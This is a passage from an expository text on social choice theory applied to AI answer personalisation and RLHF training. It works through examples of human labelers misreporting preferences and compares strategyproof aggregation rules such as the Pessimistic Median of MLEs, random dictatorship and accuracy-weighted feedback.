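Of the five premises for the refusal threshold, the premise that a single setting applies to everyone fits verbosity worst. Unlike a harmful answer, a long one mostly uses some of its reader's time and some of the developer's computing power. OpenAI's verbosity control can take a different value for every request.

If all users choose their own level, each is a dictator over their own setting, like the colleagues who each chose the colour of their own desk. This is strategyproof whatever shape their preferences have. It also solves Ana's problem with facts and reports, because she can switch between low and high.

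Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much users could gain from personal settings. They simulated 100 users with tastes drawn from their fitted model and turned each user's strongest style preferences into at most four instructions, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts with and without the instructions. According to the fitted model, the intended user would pick the personalised answer 68% of the time, compared with 49% for a user with average tastes.

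No real users judged these answers, and length was only part of the difference. Links alone accounted for 42% of the gain. Because the model is linear in length, it counts every extra word as an improvement for a user who likes longer answers, even when the instructions produce an answer that is far too long.

A company could also try to infer each user's tastes, though a visible control would make this unnecessary. In the simulation, instructions based on 40 past choices achieved 63% of the gain from knowing a user's tastes exactly. But the simulation assumed that tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next, and real histories may be short. Chen and colleagues' participants had a median of six conversations each. When the researchers used half of a person's conversations to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as length, the result was almost uncorrelated with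 the estimate from the other half.

### Where people still share a level

Someone has to choose the default, and many people will never change it. OpenAI's control is also a setting for developers, so everyone who uses an app may share one level unless the app lets them adjust it.

Letting people change a default need not give them a reason to lie when they vote on it. Suppose a person has a single peak and changing the setting takes a little effort. Their satisfaction falls as the default moves away from their peak, until the gap is large enough that they change the setting themselves. Beyond that point, their satisfaction stays level. Moving the default further from their peak therefore never helps them, which is enough to prove that the median is strategyproof. However, people who always change the setting barely care about the result, yet their votes count as much as those of people who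 keep the default.

Some assistants also write one answer for several readers. Suppose five colleagues use an assistant to summarise their meetings, and their ideal lengths are 100, 150, 200, 400 and 800 words, so the median is 200. Single-peakedness is more plausible here than for a general default, because the colleagues are all voting on the same kind of text for the same purpose.

The colleague who wants 800 words could still be an exception, because they may need a complete record for an audit. If the summary will be incomplete anyway, they might prefer it to be as short as possible. They could then report 100 to bring it down from 200 words to 150. The team could remove this motive by attaching a full transcript to every summary and voting only on the summary's length.

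## Strategyproof training from many people's comparisons

Developers usually learn which answers people prefer by showing them two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a developer uses many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores every answer. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. People don't report a peak, such as the length or level of caution they like best, so the theorems about peaks don't apply directly.

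The usual reward model assumes that labelers, the people who compare answers, choose with some randomness. If *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, a labeler prefers *y* to *y*′ with probability

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

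When labelers disagree, fitting a single set of scores to their comparisons amounts to applying a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if there are plenty of comparisons and every answer can have its own score, the fitted scores rank answers by how often they win against a randomly drawn rival. This is the same ranking that the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, produces.

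The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla compare every pair of four answers to one prompt. From best to worst, Ana ranks them A, B, C, D, Ben ranks them B, A, C, D, and Carla ranks them D, A, B, C. Ben can pretend that A is worse than C and D.

| Answer | Wins with honest labels | Wins with Ben's false labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 |

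A gets the highest score if the labels are honest, but Ben's two false labels give his favourite the highest score instead. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2023 paper by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with pointing out that RLHF can give labelers this incentive to misreport.

### Exaggerating one feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that estimate a separate reward for each labeler. They describe each answer by a list of features and assume that each labeler's reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of those features. A dishonest labeler chooses false weights and labels every pair of answers as if those weights were their own.

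The paper's first example has two labelers, two possible answers and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth, each with a weight of 1.

| | Detail | Warmth | Total reward, honest | Total reward if Ana lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Answer *b* | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Pessimistic Social Welfare is designed to maximise total reward, so it chooses *a* if both labelers are honest, and Ana gets 1/2. If she labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, the method chooses *b* and she gets 3/4. Ana can also gain from a similar lie under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler.

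Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can wipe out almost all of the achievable welfare this way. In a version of their construction with round numbers, nine labelers each put a weight of 1/9 on usefulness, while a tenth, Ana, puts a weight of 1 on a feature that hardly varies. Answer *a* has a usefulness of 0.99. Answer *b* has no usefulness, but it has 0.01 of Ana's feature and 1 of a third feature that nobody cares about. If Ana claims a weight of 1 on the third feature, *b* appears to be worth 1 and beats *a*. She gains 0.01, and the group's true total falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

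### At most one *k*th of the optimum

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that if *k* people label the data, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible total reward, however much data there is.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. There is one prompt, and each possible answer has its own feature, so a labeler can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice just under 1, and everything else close to 0. A strategyproof training method would therefore be a strategyproof voting rule on unrestricted preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must have a dictator or at most two possible outcomes.

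A method that always picks one labeler's favourite can choose badly, and so can a method that only ever picks one of two answers. Suppose each of five labelers values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at 0.99 and their last choice at 0. If the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, the first method picks an answer with a total value of 1 when it could have picked one with 4.99. The second method does even worse when all five labelers consider both of its answers nearly worthless.

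Randomising doesn't improve the bound. If the five have different favourites but share a second choice, drawing a labeler at random gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice is worth 4.95. (Gibbard's theorem on lotteries also allows rules that choose between two fixed answers, but when there are many answers these will rarely include the right one.)

The result depends on labelers being able to rank the answers in any order. A better rule is possible only if the allowed rankings are restricted, as they are in voting on a line.

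### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a restriction on what the model can do. A *policy* determines which answers the model gives to each prompt, and it has an average value for every feature. They assume that these averages fill a box, meaning that any achievable amount of detail can go with any achievable amount of warmth, and likewise for all the features. Their algorithm, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has five steps.

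1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons alone. The method uses the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE, which is the set of weights that makes the person's choices most probable.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the person labelled by. The region shrinks as the person labels more pairs.
3. Pick one point from each person's region and take the coordinatewise median. Doing this for every possible selection gives a set of possible medians.
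4. Score each policy by its average reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

If the estimates are exact, there is only one median and the rule becomes simple. Suppose a policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1.

| | Length | Warmth | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weight | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Ben's weight | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Carla's weight | 2 | 8 | −9 |
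| **Median weight** | **2** | **−2** | **3** |
| **Chosen setting** | **1** | **−1** | **1** |

The reward is a sum of separate terms, so the policy maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. With an odd number of labelers, the median is positive exactly when most of the labelers' weights are positive. The algorithm therefore amounts to a majority vote on whether to maximize or minimize each feature.

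As with any majority vote between two options, nobody can gain by lying. If Ana claimed a weight of 30 on length, nothing would change for her, and if she claimed −3, she would get the shortest answers instead of the longest.

With real data, the rule is only approximately strategyproof, because it is cautious when the median is uncertain. Suppose Ben strongly dislikes warmth, Carla strongly likes it, and Ana's weight is 0.1, so the median is Ana's weight. If the data only place it between −0.1 and 0.3, the rule leaves warmth at 0 to avoid the harm of getting the sign wrong. Ana can get more warmth by labelling as though her weight were 1, which moves the whole range above zero.

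Kleine Buening and colleagues bound what a labeler can gain from any lie. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per labeler, the gain is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

κᵢ √((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*).

The factor κᵢ is large if labeler *i*'s comparisons reveal little about some policy the method might choose. It depends on which pairs the developer shows the labeler, so the labeler can't change it. Collecting four times as many equally informative comparisons roughly halves the bound.

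They also bound how far the average reward falls short of the optimum when everyone is honest. The shortfall is at most a constant times

√(*d* log(*k*/δ)/*k*) + *k* κ* √((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*),

where κ* measures how poorly the least informative labeler's data cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the mean, and the second is the cost of estimation error. Because the second term contains *k*, recruiting more labelers can weaken the guarantee unless each of them also labels many more pairs. The same bound applies if people follow any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives, because such strategies may exaggerate a weight but never reverse its sign.

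### What the box assumption excludes

The incentive result can fail when features trade off against each other. Suppose the model can give only answers *a* and *b* from the first example. Ana's weights on detail and warmth are (1, 0), Ben's are (0.2, 1) and Carla's are (3, 0.6). The median is (1, 0.6), so *a* scores 0.8, *b* scores 0.75, and the model gives *a*. If Ana claims a weight of 3 on detail, the median becomes (3, 0.6), so *a* scores 1.8, *b* scores 2.25, and the model gives *b*, which she prefers. In a box, exaggerating a positive weight would have no effect, but here the size of the weight determines how the rule trades detail for warmth.

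The assumption also makes it hard to represent people who want something in the middle. As with the straight lines fitted to the Arena votes, a reward that is linear in length puts each person's peak at one end of the scale. Adding squared length as a feature would allow peaks in between, but the features would no longer fill a box, because the model can't set their averages independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, a policy with an average length of 0.5 must have an average squared length between 0.25 and 0.5.

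### A weak majority and an intense minority

Another problem with the welfare bound is that it relies on a lemma whose assumptions are too weak. According to the lemma, the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as the group grows, provided the weights are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails. Under those assumptions, most weights won't be very far from the mean, but most can still be on the same side of it, which can keep the median away from the mean even in a large group.

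Suppose 60% of the population have a weight of −1 on warmth and 40% have a weight of 9. The mean is 3 and the median is −1. These weights are bounded, so the tails are as light as the lemma requires, but a larger sample only makes it more certain that the median will be −1. The gap of 4 never closes. The welfare guarantee therefore needs another assumption, such as that the weights are distributed symmetrically around their mean. (The bound on the gain from lying doesn't use this lemma.)

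In this population, the median rule chooses the worst available policy.

| How the model sets warmth, from −1 to 1 | Average setting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 1 | 3 |
| Always neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a randomly drawn person | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Median rule | −1 | −3 |

Any strategyproof rule would have difficulty here because it can use only the direction of each person's preference. People with weights of 1 and 9 both want as much warmth as possible, so if the rule gave more warmth to those who claimed 9, everyone who liked warmth would claim 9. A designer could get the right result in this case by requiring more than 60% support for a cold model, but would have to know in advance which side felt more strongly.

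### Voting on each comparison

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes linear rewards, but it avoids the box assumption by letting people vote on comparisons instead of features. In its setting, the deployed model repeatedly receives a *query*, a choice between two answers, and picks one at random with probabilities that depend on its parameters.

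They summarise everything a model does by its *impact*. For each query, take the difference between the two answers' features and multiply it by the probability that the model picks the first answer, minus one half. The impact is the average of these products over all queries. In symbols,

ψ(θ) = E[α(σ(α · θ) − ½)],

where α is the difference in features and θ is the model's list of parameters. A person with weights *w* gets *w* · ψ, measured relative to a model that tosses a coin for every query.

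Suppose there are two equally common queries. In the first, the first answer has 2 more units of detail. In the second, it has 2 more units of detail and 2 fewer of warmth. If the model picks the first answer 80% of the time in the first query and 40% of the time in the second, its impact is

½ × 0.3 × (2, 0) + ½ × (−0.1) × (2, −2) = (0.2, 0.1).

Ana, who cares only about detail, is 0.2 better off than with coin tosses, and Ben, who cares only about warmth, is 0.1 better off.

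A person's reward is a complicated function of the model's parameters but a simple weighted sum of its impact. The set of possible impacts is convex, so any average of two possible impacts is also possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that each impact in the set's interior belongs to exactly one model, ignoring parameter changes that never affect a choice. Models can approximate the impacts on the boundary as closely as we like.

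This allows voting by issues, with each query as an issue. The rule uses each person's reported weights to work out which answer they prefer to each query, and these preferences count as votes. The probability of choosing an answer may depend on the votes in any way, as long as extra votes for an answer never make it less likely and a unanimously preferred answer is always chosen. Honesty is best because a person's reward is a sum over queries, and a false vote affects only its own query's term and can't improve it. The features needn't fill a box, because any combination of probabilities for the queries gives an impact that some model can achieve or approach.

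### One model in place of a lottery

One such rule makes each answer's probability equal to its share of the votes. If two of three people prefer the first answer, the model picks it two-thirds of the time. The average result is the same as drawing a person at random and using that person's ideal model, so the rule is a random dictatorship. The designer may give people unequal chances of being drawn but must fix those chances before seeing any reports.

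The developer doesn't have to train a model for each person and draw one of them by lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues' theorem implies that a single model can match or approach the lottery's average impact, which gives everyone the same expected reward as the lottery, or nearly the same. This model may not pick every answer with the same probability as the lottery does, because only the average impact has to match and there are usually many more queries than features.

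Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, for any fixed probabilities of selecting each person, there are preferences under which random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal welfare. The example of the weak majority and intense minority shows why, since the lottery reflects how many people prefer each option but not how strongly they prefer it.

The losses were smaller when the researchers simulated the rule on data about real choices. In one of their four datasets, Community Alignment, people in five countries compared AI answers. The researchers used the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses and estimated each annotator's weights on 15 features of the answers. Random dictatorship, with each annotator equally likely to be chosen, gave an average reward 26.0% below the optimum.

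| Dataset | Average gap between majority and minority | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. A gap of 60 points means the average query split annotators 80 to 20. Some annotators still did worse than they would have with coin tosses, under both random dictatorship and the policy with the highest average reward.

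These figures depend on how the researchers measured strength of feeling. Their model infers large weights from consistent choices, so someone who chooses carefully may appear to care more than someone who feels strongly but clicks carelessly. The estimated weights predicted 74.5% of the Community Alignment choices held back for testing. The researchers also treated people's past choices as honest, so the simulation measures the loss strategyproofness would cause but not how much people would lie without it.

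### When ordinary RLHF rewards a lie

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels and fits one reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that, under their assumptions, this has the same effect as answering each query by picking a labeler at random and copying that person's choice. Pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof if labelers always choose the answer they prefer. If everyone also labels the same mix of queries, it is a random dictatorship.

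The results rest on different assumptions, which is why this seems to contradict the earlier examples where Ben manipulated the Borda count and Ana exaggerated her dislike of warmth.

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples | Wojtowicz and colleagues' strategyproof limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | A separate reward for each labeler | One reward fitted to everyone's labels |
| Labels | Noisy, but with enough data to reveal the size of each weight | Free of noise, so they reveal only which answer a person prefers |
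| Deployed model | Gives the answer with the highest combined reward | Chooses between two answers at random |
| Queries | Training pairs can differ from those in use | Training and use have the same mix of pairs |
| Rewards | Linear in known features | Linear in known features |

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that pooled RLHF rewards people for exaggerating their preferences when their labels are noisy. Suppose Ana likes one answer slightly better than another, so that when she labels honestly she picks it 70% of the time. If she labels as though her preference were ten times as strong, she picks it almost every time, and the model learns to pick it more often. She never has to choose an answer she likes less. The more she exaggerates, the closer she comes to always picking the answer she prefers, as she would if her labels had no noise. In that noise-free limit, the method is strategyproof.

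This kind of exaggeration may hardly count as lying, but it can still hurt the group, because the noise in honest labels reflects how much people care. For example, suppose a warm answer and a cold one differ by one unit of warmth, in the population where 60% have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of 9. With honest noisy labels, those who mildly dislike warmth still pick the warm answer 27% of the time and the others almost always pick it, so it wins about 56% of comparisons. If everyone exaggerates, it wins only 40%, and the average reward is lower than if a coin toss decided between the answers.

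**The deployed model.** Ben gained from false labels under the Borda count because the developer used only the answer with the highest score. Noise played no part, since all the labels in that example were noise-free. If the model instead had to choose between two of the four answers, with each pair coming up equally often, Ben's expected reward would be the same as if a randomly drawn labeler decided each pair. He would then do better to be honest, because his false labels would make A less likely to beat C and D, which he dislikes, without making B more likely to beat A.

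**The mix of queries.** Ben's lie works again if the pairs used in training differ from the pairs the deployed model chooses between. Suppose he labels all six pairs, but the deployed model only chooses between A and B. His false labels about C and D no longer hurt him, and they still raise B's score above A's, so the model picks B more than half the time.

**Linear rewards.** The fitted model matches the labelers' choices only on average, feature by feature. If Ben cares about something the features leave out, a false label on one pair could change the model's choices on other pairs in a way that benefits him. Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features to test how much linearity matters for welfare, but they did not test its effect on incentives. In Community Alignment, a model designed as if rewards were linear lost 4.0% of the achievable reward when the true rewards included the squared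 terms.

A chatbot is closer to the setting in which Ben's lie works. It writes an answer instead of choosing between two given ones, and training pushes it towards answers with high scores. As Halpern and colleagues explain, if this push is strong, a small difference in score can shift a lot of probability from one answer to another. The prompts and answers that labelers see may also differ from later ones. Pooled RLHF could still be nearly strategyproof for a model that picks from pairs like those in its training data, but that result isn't a reason to expect the same of chatbots in general.

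### Labelers who want influence

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) assumes that labelers want influence over the combined feedback for its own sake, whereas the labelers discussed so far care about what the model does. In each round, labelers report the probability that one answer is better than another. The system combines their reports, and each labeler wants as much total weight in the result as possible over all the rounds.

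The median is no longer strategyproof. Suppose Ana's honest report is 0.2, but everyone else reports 0.7. The median is 0.7 whatever she reports. She gets no weight if she reports 0.2, because her report can't be the median, but if she reports 0.7 she has the same chance as everyone else of being the one whose report counts. Hao and Duan show that everybody can end up reporting the same number, which can be any number, regardless of what anyone believes.

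This doesn't contradict the theorems about the median, because Ana's preferences here are not about the outcome. In the office, she would have gained nothing by copying her colleagues' number, since the temperature would have stayed the same. Here she gains even though the result stays at 0.7. One premise for voting on a refusal threshold was that a report affects nothing the person cares about except the setting. That premise fails for a labeler who wants to be influential, and it may fail for one whose pay depends on agreeing with the others.

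Hao and Duan's remedy is to reward accuracy. After each round, the system observes which answer customers actually preferred and recomputes each labeler's weight as

new weight = old weight × (1 − *a* × average squared error),

where *a* is a small positive number. The error is the gap between the labeler's report and the customers' verdict, which counts as 1 if they preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. Someone who believes that the first answer has a 70% chance of winning expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Honest reports therefore give labelers the most weight they can expect. If the system chooses *a* to suit the number of rounds, its average error per round approaches that of the best single labeler, or improves on it. Under the mean or the median, a gap can remain however long the process runs.

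With this method, labelers honestly predict what customers will prefer, which may differ from what the labelers themselves want the model to do. The method also needs a judgment to score those predictions against. Customers can provide it when the question is which of two summaries they found more useful. But when people disagree about how cautious a model should be, customers' choices show only what customers want, and a labeler who speaks for people harmed by the model's answers would be given less weight for disagreeing with customers.
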